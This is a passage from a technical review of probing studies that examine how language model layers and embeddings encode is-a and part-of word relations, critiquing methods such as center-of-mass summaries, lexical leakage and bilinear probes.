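The double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and $k/15$ on average if the directions are random. The measure compares whole sets because any nonzero linear combination of eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues is also an eigenvector. In the four-word example, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ is as valid an eigenvector as the last two in the table. If a model's second eigenvector were $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, separating small animals from large ones, $g(2)$ would be 0.5, which is the chance level for two directions out of four.

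The word2vec vectors fit the predictions well above chance across the sampled roots. They beat two baselines, one that shuffles vectors across the whole vocabulary and a stricter one that shuffles only the 15 vectors within each tree. The result is similar for most of the 144 roots that allow seven-word trees. The paper computes the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of $M$ instead of training them, so the test shows only that a simple rule about distance describes the co-occurrence counts of real words, despite the scatter.

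The tests on language models use vectors that came from actual training. Their coverage of the layers is small:

| Model | Vectors examined | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | unembedding matrix, whitened | above both baselines |
| Gemma 2B | unembedding matrix, centered only | above both baselines |
| Gemma 2B | hidden states after layer 9 | above both baselines, but much weaker |
| Llama 3.2 1B | hidden states after layer 8 | above both baselines, but much weaker |

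Both layers are middle layers, at a relative depth of 0.5. They were chosen in advance and the paper tests no others, so it can't show whether the fit rises or falls across the layers. The weaker fit in the middle may also come from the prompts, which are single capitalized words such as "Animal". That is a different token from " animal" with a space before it. The tokenizer may also split a rarer word into several tokens, and the paper uses only the last one.

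The paper does not test the input embedding separately, but Gemma 2B uses the same matrix for input and output, so the result for its unembedding matrix also applies to the vectors that enter its first layer. At least in this model, much of the hierarchy is present before any layer has run.

It is less certain that co-occurrence causes the arrangement. Vectors built from the fitted distance rule alone also reproduce the near-right angles that Park and colleagues measured, so those angles don't require a special mechanism for hierarchy. But the theory describes word2vec, and the paper describes extending it to transformer training as an open problem. A language model could arrive at the same arrangement for additional reasons, such as because it helps predict the next word.

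### The embedding layer as a baseline

Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so a pattern in the embedding can persist through many layers even if none of them contribute to it. A study that probes layers 1 to 32 for a word's category should therefore also probe the embedding, layer 0. If a probe is almost as accurate there as at layer 12, most of its accuracy at layer 12 may come from the identity of the word.

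Correcting the later layers' scores by subtracting the layer 0 score can hide what those layers add. A layer may lose some of the embedding's information about a word's usual category while gaining information about its sense in the current sentence. If the two changes cancel out, the layer appears to add nothing. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solves this by training one probe on the embedding alone and another on the embedding together with the hidden state. The difference between their scores measures what the hidden state adds, even if it has lost some of the embedding's information.

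The choice between simple subtraction and conditional probing can change how information appears to vary with depth. In ELMo, an older model with two layers above its embedding, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about a word's part of speech at the first layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline was a loss of information that the embedding already had. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers. For named entities, such as people and places, both methods showed the same trend across layers. Labeling named entities is closer to is-a relations than labeling parts of speech, though the labels are much coarser than WordNet's.

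Place names need a further baseline because many of them have several tokens and so no single embedding. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicts the coordinates of places around the world from short letter sequences in their names, without using a language model, and explains 61% of the variance. Published probes on Llama 2 recovered 63% to 77% of the remaining variance, so the model encodes more about location than these letter sequences do. But for locations within New York City, the letter sequences explained 33% of the variance, while the published probes explained 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for the 70-billion-parameter one. A probe that assigns cities to countries could also benefit from spelling.

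Fixed word vectors also contain a good deal of geographic information. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a co-occurrence model based only on the distances between US states predicts the main patterns in the states' vectors, both in word embeddings and inside language models. If vectors form a rough map, a probe could predict which region contains a city from the city's position on the map, even if the model doesn't separately represent the part-of relation.

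Such patterns don't depend on particular pairs of words appearing together. The months of the year form a circle in word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues found that the circle remains when they remove all co-occurrences between months. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", carry enough information to restore it. If hierarchies work the same way, "beagle" could end up near "dog" even in a corpus where the two words never appear together.

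Layers can still change the geometry. "May" is both a month and a common verb, and the same fixed vector represents both. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months' hidden states form a better circle as they pass through the layers. An embedding baseline would help separate this kind of improvement from structure already present at the start.

### Do hidden states share the matrix's directions?

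The direction for "animal" in the unembedding matrix can differ from the one that separates animal contexts from others in the hidden states. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that training tends to align the two. In the paper, "embedding" means the vector for a whole context, which corresponds to the last hidden state rather than an entry in the input table.

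In its model of language, a text expresses a set of yes-or-no concepts, and each token corresponds to one combination of them. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of "king" and "queen", which differ only in gender. Let $h_1$ be the state for a context that calls for a male word and $h_0$ the state for one that calls for a female word. To make the wrong word very unlikely in both contexts, training has to reduce

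$$e^{-\Delta \cdot h_1} + e^{\Delta \cdot h_0}.$$

Each small step of gradient descent moves $h_1$ in the direction of $\Delta$ and $h_0$ in the opposite direction, so the difference $h_1 - h_0$ turns towards $\Delta$. It also moves $\Delta$ towards $h_1$ and away from $h_0$. The paper proves that the cosine between $\Delta$ and $h_1 - h_0$ approaches 1.

The proof covers one concept at a time, in contexts that specify nothing else. It assumes that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, and that each can move freely, whereas a transformer computes its states with shared weights. The model also fits hierarchies poorly because it lets concepts be on or off in any combination, but no token is a mammal without being an animal. Simulations that left out some combinations still produced linear directions.

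With three to seven concepts and every combination present, the simulations gave average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2-7B, the paper compared pairs of translated sentences with 27 contrasts between tokens. Matching contrasts aligned better than unrelated ones, but their cosines were lower than in the simulations. The paper did not test is-a relations. The argument gives some reason to expect the "animal" direction of the unembedding matrix to appear in the last hidden state, but it predicts nothing about layer 12.

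### Names, senses and individuals

Co-occurrence in this theory is symmetric, so it measures how closely two words are related but not which of them is the broader term. "Bird" is one step from both its parent "animal" and its child "sparrow", so the theory predicts the same similarity for both pairs. Likewise, "sparrow" is two steps from both its grandparent "animal" and its sibling "eagle". The eigenvectors contain some information about level, but a word's nearest neighbors are not enough to identify its parent.

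The tests also exclude names with several words and allow only one sense per word, so they leave out the cases where a model's layers matter most. Only the layers can adapt the vector for "bank" to a sentence about a river. At the position of "Ruth", a model can't distinguish Babe Ruth from any other Ruth until attention has brought in the word "Babe".

The theory also predicts only the average arrangement of common nouns, not whether a model has learned a particular fact about an individual. Osaka, for example, appears in text near Japan, but also near Kyoto and Tokyo, and the general tendency of related words to appear together does not determine which of these is the country. A probe that works at layer 12 but fails on the embeddings is therefore stronger evidence that the layers contributed something when it is tested on names and ambiguous words than when it is tested on a word like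 "sparrow".

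## Probes for is-a relations at each layer

Probes can distinguish is-a pairs from other word pairs well above chance, but their accuracy depends heavily on which words are in their training data. The layers where the relation is clearest are less certain. Studies of BERT, an older model, mostly point to its lower layers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) places the relation in the middle layers of three decoder-only models, but it relies on a statistic that comes out near the middle for almost any set of results.

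### Early work on BERT

Google trained BERT, released in 2018, to fill in missing words. Each position can therefore draw on the words both before and after it, unlike in a decoder-only model.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for eight labeling tasks on BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Parts of speech became readable first, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). None of the tasks used word pairs from WordNet. The closest to an is-a task was labeling names by type, such as place or organization. Probes could label many names correctly after one layer, but others needed many more. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes limited to lower layers labeled Toronto a place, while those with access to higher layers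 labeled it an organization, the sports team.

Tenney and colleagues used two methods to find which layers hold the information for a task. First, they trained a series of probes, each with access to the embedding and all layers up to a certain point, and measured how much each added layer improved the results. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, which they attribute to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Second, they let a probe combine all the layers and looked at how much weight it gave each one. Most of the weight fell on layers 9 to 20. For semantic tasks, the information was spread over nearly the whole network.

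de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found a similar spread within a single task, labeling parts of speech in Dutch. They suggest that combining layers may be more useful than choosing the best one.

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, looked for categories without training a probe. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and sorted their vectors into 1,000 clusters at each layer of the 12-layer BERT. They counted the clusters in which at least 90% of the words belonged to one WordNet category, such as food or plants. Matches were more common at the embedding and lower layers and declined after the middle, to only 39 of the 1,000 clusters at the last layer. This is evidence against the claim in the paper's abstract that the higher layers learn semantic relations.

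Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, likewise report that lower layers carry more context-independent knowledge about words, although this knowledge is spread across several layers. Both results fit the evidence that word co-occurrence already gives the embedding much of its hierarchy.

### New words in familiar categories

A probe can score well on is-a pairs by memorizing words. If "animal" is usually the correct parent in the training data, the probe can learn to accept any pair that contains "animal", regardless of the other word. Researchers call this lexical memorization. It is a form of leakage, in which the training data reveal answers to the test.

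*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) tested how much a probe's success depends on familiar words. It used nouns with a single sense and nine parent categories, including bird, insect, fish, vehicle and tool. The wrong pairs were deliberately hard to rule out by general similarity. For example, "robin" might be paired with "insect", another kind of animal. The probe was a small network with one hidden layer. Its input was the vectors of both words, taken from separate Wikipedia sentences, plus their difference and product.

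| Input to the probe | Accuracy, familiar parents and new children | Accuracy, parents and children both new |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only, from BERT | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Both words, best fixed word vectors | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| Both words, from BERT | 92.8% | 58.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The probe that saw only the parent did no better than that, so memorizing popular parents doesn't explain the 92.8%. (Cao and colleagues describe the easier condition the wrong way round, with new parents and familiar children.)

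More likely, the probe learned a separate rule for each category, such as one that recognizes words for birds and another that recognizes words for fish. These rules would work for a bird that wasn't in the training data, but would be useless for a whole category that wasn't. If this is right, BERT's vectors contain enough information to sort nouns into categories, but the probe found no general pattern that links any child to its parent.

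The weak result for new parents doesn't prove that no such pattern exists. With nine categories and three-fold cross-validation, the probe would have learned from only about six parents, which is very few for learning a general relation. Ravichander and colleagues also used only BERT's output vectors in their main experiments, so those results don't show whether an earlier layer would have done better.

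When BERT itself filled in the blank by choosing among the nine categories, it got 67.5% right for sentences like "A robin is a ___" but only 44.1% for plurals like "Robins are ___". For "cars are", it ranked "trees" above "vehicles". It answered both forms correctly for 36.6% of the nouns. A probe trained on one wording may therefore reveal little about how the model handles another.

Leakage can also occur through chains of pairs. In a study of transitivity by Lin and Ng (2022), which Cao and colleagues review, a probe that accepted both links of a chain also accepted the pair formed by its ends about 80% of the time. But the probe's training data mixed direct and indirect pairs. A probe trained on beagle/dog, dog/animal, and beagle/animal can learn transitivity from those examples rather than from the model's geometry. Cao and colleagues recommend training on direct pairs only.

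### Levels and distances in the tree

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, predicted positions in the WordNet tree instead of judging pairs. They trained one probe to estimate a word's level and another to estimate the number of steps between two words. Each probe rotates the hidden states with a matrix $R$ and then stretches or shrinks each coordinate with a list of factors $s$:

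$$\lVert s \odot R h_i \rVert^2 \approx \text{level of word } i, \qquad \lVert s \odot R(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{steps between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Each probe learns its own $R$ and $s$. A factor of zero removes a coordinate, so the number of nonzero factors shows how many coordinates the probe needs.

In BERT-large, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates, the probe for level needed only 19. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true levels (1 would mean all the words were in the right order). The probe for distance needed 263 coordinates to reach a correlation of 0.81. When training penalized the use of extra coordinates, it reached 0.79 with 92 and 0.74 with 52. A word's level is a single number, while the distances between words have to reflect all the branches of the tree, so it makes sense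 that distance needs more coordinates.

Both probes did best at about layers 6 to 8, a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.33, while the corresponding probes for grammatical structure did best at about layers 16 to 18. This is the clearest evidence from BERT that is-a information is easiest to read from fairly low layers.

The evidence is still weaker than the correlations suggest. Limisiewicz and Mareček split the training and test data by sentence, so a common word like "dog" could appear in both, and a probe could learn its level in the hierarchy from the training sentences. They also compared only the 24 layers, without the embedding as a baseline, so the early peak may mostly reflect the word's identity. Cao and colleagues point out that the distance test also covers only words within the same sentence.

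### Five kinds of word pair in three models

Diera and Scherp extended this kind of work to decoder-only models. They compared the small research model Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations (hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They didn't include part-of relations. About two-thirds of the words were nouns, and the rest were verbs and adjectives.

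Each pair appears in three prompts: "The word A relates to B", "A and B are connected" and "Consider A and B together". At each layer, a linear probe uses the hidden states, averaged over all tokens in the prompt, to choose among the five classes. The probes are trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the other 20%, with no word in both sets, which prevents the most direct kind of lexical leakage.

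The table gives the average accuracy over all layers, followed by the accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would give 0.20.

| Class | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.66, 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| Synonymy | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Antonymy | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Unrelated | 0.49, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.86, 0.93 |

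Probe accuracy rises with model size for every class. Diera and Scherp describe a consistent order of difficulty, with synonymy hardest, but on Llama hypernymy has the lowest average accuracy. On Llama, the probe also recognized unrelated pairs better than it recognized either is-a relation.

The 14-point gap between hypernymy and hyponymy on Llama must come from the direction in which the prompts present the words, the choice of pairs or the probe. It can't mean that the model encodes one fact and not the other, because the two are the same relation read in opposite directions.

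The test is easier than that of Ravichander and colleagues because it has no class for siblings, such as beagle and poodle, and no false parents, such as insect for robin. A probe could score well by detecting only that two words are related and that one is more general than the other. That is useful information about the hierarchy, but it doesn't identify which general word is the parent.

Diera and Scherp also trained probes on the separate outputs of attention and the MLP. Neither output matched the complete hidden state overall. On Llama the MLP did slightly better than attention, while on the smaller models the two were mostly about equal. For hyponymy, attention beat the complete state on Pythia and GPT-2, but not on Llama. The complete state has an advantage because it includes everything earlier layers have added, whereas the two outputs contain only the current layer's additions.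 The results don't show that the MLP computes the relation, since it could be passing on information from its input.

### Which word is broader

To test whether the probes could tell the broader word from the narrower one, Diera and Scherp reversed the two words in each pair and swapped the labels hypernymy and hyponymy. On Llama, accuracy for pairs that started as hypernymy fell from 0.88 to 0.81. For pairs that started as hyponymy it fell from 0.89 to 0.65. (These figures come from separate test sets, so they don't match the table above.)

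A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer to both versions of a pair and be right about only one, so its two accuracies at any one layer could add up to at most 1. Llama's accuracies add up to 1.69 and 1.54. The limit isn't exact because the two accuracies may come from different layers, but the sums exceed it by enough to suggest that the averaged states contain information about direction.

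In this setup, a probe can't tell a pair from its reverse using the embeddings alone, because the average of the token embeddings for "The word dog relates to animal" stays the same if "dog" and "animal" change places. The probe needs information that the layers add. An accuracy curve for reversed pairs would show at which layer the two versions become distinguishable, but Diera and Scherp give only the peak figures and mention that original and reversed pairs often peak at different layers.

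They conclude from the larger drop for hyponymy that models favor hypernymy. But reversing a hyponymy pair turns it into a hypernymy pair, so the 0.65 measures how often the probe recognizes hypernymy. The probe could just be worse at recognizing hypernymy, as it was in the main experiment. The paper is also inconsistent about which order counts as hypernymy. One table gives "dog" followed by "animal" as its example, while the description of the reversal test gives "animal" followed by "dog".

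### Interventions on the probe

Diera and Scherp next looked for smaller parts of the hidden state that encode each relation. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, here 32,768 per layer. They trained a probe on these features and selected the features with the largest weights for each relation, 256 on Llama and 296 on the smaller models.

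They then added a relation's features to unrelated pairs. On Llama, this switched the probe's choice among the four relations to hypernymy for a net 69% of pairs, or to hyponymy for a net 75%. Removing the features from pairs that did have the relation changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 35% of cases for hypernymy and 41% for hyponymy. The probe's margin over the next-best relation shrank by only 0.18 standardized units for hypernymy, compared with 0.94 for hyponymy. Effects were weaker on Pythia and GPT-2, where additions switched the probe's answer for at most 25% of pairs and removals for at most 20%.

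From this, Diera and Scherp infer that Llama has many redundant features for hypernymy, so removing some does little damage, while hyponymy depends on a small set. The difference in margins is better evidence for this than the removal percentages, which are weak evidence on their own. The percentages count every pair, including those the probe already got wrong, so a relation with lower accuracy has fewer correct answers to lose.

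The experiments measured changes in the probe's answer, not whether Llama became more or less likely to continue a sentence with "animal", and the paper makes no claim about the model's own output. Selecting the features with the largest weights also favors large effects, because a linear probe responds most to those features. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect, which confirms that the probe relied on the selected features but doesn't show that the model does. The paper reports these results only for the layer with the largest effect, so they provide little evidence about depth.

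### Why the center of mass is near the middle

Diera and Scherp write that the bulk of the relation signal lies in the middle layers. Their main evidence is the center of mass, an average of the layer numbers that gives more weight to layers with higher accuracy. For $L$ layers numbered from 0, with accuracy $a_{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, it is

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{1}{L-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \ell\, a_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} a_{\ell}}.$$

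Layer 0 in this formula is the model's first layer, not the embedding. The result is 0 if only the first layer has nonzero accuracy and 1 if only the last layer does. All the values in the study are close to 0.5.

If accuracy is the same at every layer, the formula gives exactly 0.5, even if the probe is only guessing. Accuracy never comes close to zero in these experiments, so every layer gets substantial weight and the average stays near the middle.

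If accuracy in a model with five layers, numbered 0 to 4, rises from 0.60 to 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the accuracies add up to 3.32. The layer numbers times the accuracies add up to $0 + 0.62 + 1.30 + 2.10 + 3.00 = 7.02$. Dividing the second sum by the first gives an average layer of 2.11, and dividing that by 4, the number of the last layer, gives a center of mass of 0.53. The center of mass is therefore near the middle of the model, even though the relation is easiest to read at the last layer.

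Other summaries of the same five numbers give very different answers:

| Summary | Relative position |
|---|---|
| Center of mass of accuracy | 0.53 |
| Center of mass of accuracy above chance (0.20) | 0.54 |
| Average layer, weighted by the gain over the previous layer | 0.72 |
| Center of mass of accuracy above the first layer | 0.80 |
| Layer with the highest accuracy | 1.00 |

The third row uses the formula of Tenney and colleagues, although they calculated the gains using probes with access to all earlier layers. Subtracting chance accuracy hardly helps, because most of the accuracy above chance is already present at the first layer. A center of mass is more informative for quantities that can fall to zero, such as the effects of activation patching.

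The same problem could affect the result for Llama. Suppose hypernymy accuracy rose in a straight line from 0.57 at the first layer to 0.75 at the last. The average would be 0.66 and the peak 0.75, as reported, and the center of mass would be 0.52. If accuracy instead fell from 0.75 to 0.57, the center of mass would be 0.48, so a value near 0.5 is compatible with either trend.

The layer with the highest accuracy doesn't settle the question, because its position varies between relations and models without a consistent order. Its confidence intervals are also broad, and may still understate the uncertainty. Each class has about 200 test pairs, each used in three prompts, which makes about 600 examples. The reported margin of 0.03 around hypernymy's peak on Llama is about what 600 independent examples would give, but the three prompts for a pair aren't independent. With 200 independent examples,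 the margin would be about 0.06, and small differences between neighboring layers would mean even less.

The best layer can vary greatly between models on other tasks too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the best layer for reading semantic roles is at a relative depth of 0.17 in Pythia-70M and 0.92 in GPT-2 small, both of which Diera and Scherp studied. The average of these depths is near the middle, where neither model has its best layer.

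Accuracy at different layers also depended on the wording. When Diera and Scherp tested Llama with a new prompt, "A occurs with B", the average accuracy across layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47, but the peak rose from 0.84 to 0.92. With just the two words and no sentence, the average was 0.55 and the peak 0.74. Diera and Scherp take the 0.92 peak as a sign that the information survives and that the probe is only badly calibrated. But they choose the best layer separately for each relation, so hyponymy and antonymy would also both have high peaks if the probe gave almost everything the first label at one layer and the second label at another.

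Diera and Scherp also conclude, more cautiously, that no single layer is responsible for a relation. Their results support this better than they support a concentration in the middle layers, though similar accuracy at many layers doesn't mean that each layer contributes.

### "Concept depth" is about tasks

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring Concept Depth* that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. The paper doesn't test whether this order extends to hierarchies, with "animal" appearing at an earlier layer than "beagle". Its "concepts" are nine datasets with yes-or-no labels, including facts about cities, the sentiment of film reviews and the outcome of coin flips. It ranks them by difficulty, not by level in a hierarchy.

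Jin and colleagues' ranking of datasets by difficulty is partly circular. They measured how accurately three chat models answered each dataset, but they also counted a dataset as easy if a probe could classify it well in the early or middle layers, so by definition easy datasets can't need deep layers. Two of the hardest datasets, on coin flips and multi-step questions, also don't fit a simple progression, since probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell.

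The paper also summarizes a curve by its jumping point and its converging point. The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy is at least 10% higher, in relative terms, than at the previous layer. The converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but its formula gives the last layer where accuracy changed by less than 3%. On a curve that stays flat to the end, that would be the final layer rather than the layer where the plateau began. The five-layer example above has neither point, because each step raises accuracy by 3% to 8%.

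### What a better test would need

The simplest improvement would be to publish the probe's accuracy at every layer, including the embedding, instead of one number per relation. Conditional probing could then measure what each layer adds to the embedding. A useful summary would be the first layer at which the probe reaches, say, 90% of its total improvement over the embedding. The confidence interval for that layer should come from resampling word pairs, keeping all prompts for a pair together.

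The pairs should include siblings, false parents and both orders of every true pair, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting relatedness or generality alone. The test should use far more than nine parents, all new to the probe. Measuring the hidden state at each word separately would also help. In a decoder-only model, the state at the first word can't depend on the second, so averaging the two states mixes information derived from the first word alone with information derived from the pair. The state at "beagle", before "dog" has appeared, is more relevant to where a model represents that a beagle is a dog.

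## Probes for part-of relations

Layer-by-layer evidence on part-of relations is scarce. In the most detailed study, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao and colleagues tested six relations in three kinds of language model, but most of their results come from the last layer. They gave their probe a separate vector for each word, tested it only on new words and checked both orders of each pair, which avoided several weaknesses of the is-a probes. The probe recognized part-of pairs better than chance in all three models, but it rarely got both orders of a pair right.

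### Scoring a pair with a matrix

The probe is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies the vectors of two words with a matrix between them. If $e_w$ is the hidden state of the target word and $e_v$ that of the other word, the score for relation $r$ is

$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v.$$

The probe learns one matrix $W_r$ for each relation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the paper's notation, a pair is an example of holonymy if the part comes first, as in leg and body, and of meronymy if the whole comes first.

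The product $W_r^{\top} e_w$ is a vector that depends only on the target word and the relation. The score is the inner product of this vector with $e_v$, so each target word sets a flat boundary in the space, with high-scoring words on one side of it. A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the vectors be $(2, 1)$ for "wheel", $(-1, 1)$ for "page", $(1, 3)$ for "car" and $(-3, -2)$ for "book", and let the matrix for holonymy be

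$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For "wheel", the vector $W^{\top} e_w$ is $(-1, 2)$. This gives "car" a score of $-1 + 6 = 5$ and "book" a score of $3 - 4 = -1$, so they lie on opposite sides of the boundary. For "page", the vector is $(-1, -1)$, which gives "book" a score of 5 and "car" a score of −4. The same matrix can therefore match each part with its own whole, including parts that were not in the training data.

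With "car" as the target and "wheel" as the other word, the score is −5, so a car doesn't score as part of a wheel under this matrix. A symmetric matrix would give the same score in both orders, which would suit synonymy. The probe learns a separate matrix for meronymy. Ideally, it would be the transpose of the holonymy matrix, so that "car, wheel" gets the same score for meronymy as "wheel, car" gets for holonymy, but the training doesn't enforce this.

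(In the real probe the boundary is not at zero. It lies where the score for holonymy equals the highest score among the other relations.)

### About 700 part-whole links

The words come from SemCor, a set of 352 older American texts in which annotators marked each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with its WordNet sense. Cao and colleagues kept only nouns, excluding names, abbreviations and multiword expressions. For each noun, they took its hidden state in the sentence, averaging over tokens if the word had more than one.

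Cao and colleagues then took the relations between the senses from WordNet, which gave 353 pairs for holonymy and 354 for meronymy, compared with 3,571 for hypernymy and 3,573 for hyponymy. A pair such as leg and body could count as either holonymy or meronymy, depending on its order, so they kept each pair in only one order, chosen at random. The two part-of labels therefore cover 707 different pairs, about a tenth of the number for is-a.

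The 186,536 training examples for holonymy come from far fewer links between words, because every occurrence of one word is paired with every occurrence of the other in a different sentence. If "leg" occurred 20 times and "body" 30 times, that link would supply up to 600 examples. The average holonymy link supplies 528. Frequent words can therefore have a large influence on the scores.

To prevent lexical leakage, Cao and colleagues divided the dictionary forms of the words into four groups, trained the probe on three and tested it on the fourth. They dropped any pair with one word in the training groups and the other in the test group. They also removed pairs from the same sentence, since the probe might recognize the shared sentence instead of the relation. This test is stricter than those in most of the is-a studies, but it discards a lot of data. If the words are assigned to groups at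 random, only one link in sixteen has both its words in a given test group. That leaves about 22 holonymy links for testing and 199 for training a matrix that has 16.8 million entries for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Recognizing the relation and its direction

The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder-only model; ModernBERT-large, a recent 28-layer relative of BERT; and LLaDA-8B, a 32-layer diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked words over several steps. It also used fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, as a baseline without layers.

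Each cell below gives predictability, then directionality. Predictability is the F1 score for recognizing the relation. Directionality is the share of pairs for which the probe predicted both the correct relation and, when the words were swapped, its reverse. Both figures are reported after subtracting the score of a probe trained on random vectors, which can learn only how common each label is.

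| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.23, 0.12 | 0.19, 0.04 | 0.25, 0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.06 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Holonymy | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.02 | 0.27, 0.07 |
| Meronymy | 0.12, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.21, 0.07 |

On Llama, holonymy appears slightly easier to recognize than hypernymy, but this depends on subtracting the random probe's F1 score from the real probe's. The real probe scored 0.32 for holonymy and 0.49 for hypernymy. The random probe also scored higher on hypernymy, at about 0.24 against 0.05 for holonymy, because hypernymy is a far more common label. This left the real probe more room to improve on holonymy. It achieved 28% of the possible improvement for holonymy and 33% for hypernymy.

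The low directionality scores may reflect weak recognition of part-of relations rather than confusion between parts and wholes. The probe must choose the correct label, out of seven, for both orders of a pair, so a pair also fails if the probe labels one order unrelated. On Llama, the F1 scores before subtraction were 0.32 and 0.26 for the two part-of labels. If the probe found about that share of the pairs and answered the two orders independently, it would get both right about 8% of the time. This is close to the actual figure of 7%, so weak recognition is enough to explain the result. A better test of direction would count only pairs that the probe recognized as part-of in both orders, and measure how often it got the direction right.

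fastText's score of 0.14 for holonymy is close to the 0.17 of ModernBERT and LLaDA, while Llama is well ahead. This suggests that much of what the probe reads in the first two models could come from fixed information about the words. fastText isn't these models' own embedding, though, and its vectors have only 300 coordinates, so the comparison doesn't measure what their layers add.

The paper's significance tests can't confirm small differences between models. Cao and colleagues compared two models across ten repetitions of the four-way split, requiring a p-value below about 0.00008. As they describe the test, it can't produce a value that low, because ten paired results can be swapped in only 1,024 ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value about 0.001. The repetitions also reuse the same 707 links, so agreement between them doesn't show that other parts and wholes would give the same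 result.

The study also tested whether a probe trained on direct is-a links generalizes to longer chains, such as robin to animal. On Llama, it did better than the random probe for chains of two to six steps, but the advantage shrank with distance and disappeared at nine. Cao and colleagues did not run this test on part-of because they consider that relation non-transitive.

### Removing the word or its context

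Cao and colleagues then removed either the word or its context and trained new probes on the resulting states. For the two bidirectional models, they removed the word by replacing it with a mask token. For Llama, they used the state at the preceding token, which the model computes before it processes the word.

They removed the context by changing attention in two ways. In one version, each token could attend only to itself, and in the other, it attended equally to every token available to it. The table gives the average change in predictability from removing the word, then from removing the context.

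| Relation | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | −0.11, −0.15 | −0.12, −0.17 | −0.17, −0.06 |
| Hyponymy | −0.07, −0.14 | −0.04, −0.10 | −0.17, −0.04 |
| Holonymy | −0.03, −0.13 | −0.03, −0.15 | −0.15, −0.10 |
| Meronymy | −0.03, −0.12 | 0.00, −0.13 | −0.08, −0.07 |

Context matters more than the word itself in ModernBERT and LLaDA, but less in Llama. The paper's results section twice states the opposite, but its abstract and conclusion agree with the table. Context can reach a word's vector only through attention, so the losses from removing it are evidence that the layers contribute to what the probe reads. On Llama, removing context lowers the probe's performance more on part-of than on is-a. The layers may therefore add more to part-of, though with so few links the difference could be due to chance.

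Neither kind of removal is complete. When a token attends equally to all the others, its vector still contains an average of their contents, which can reveal the topic. When a word is masked, the model predicts it from the final state at the mask token. In a sentence about someone breaking a leg while skiing, ModernBERT can probably predict "leg" from the words on either side, so masking it may remove little information. Llama has to predict it from the preceding words alone. This could explain part of the difference between the models, even if they encode part-of in the same way.

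The models may also differ in how much information about the word itself remains at the last layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes to recover a word's dictionary form at each layer. In English, accuracy fell most with depth in encoder-only models, which include ModernBERT, and least in large decoders. That fits the results for ModernBERT and Llama, but it means the balance between word and context could be different at layer 12. This balance may not change smoothly with depth, either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a token's identity is easiest to read in the earliest layers, but that its influence can persist in the middle layers even as it becomes harder to read.

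### Four bands of layers

The last layer may be a poor choice for Llama in particular, because its state is used to predict the next word. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in Llama-2, whereas later layers are usually more informative in encoder models. If the same is true of Llama 3.1, the scores above understate how much information about parts and wholes the model encodes.

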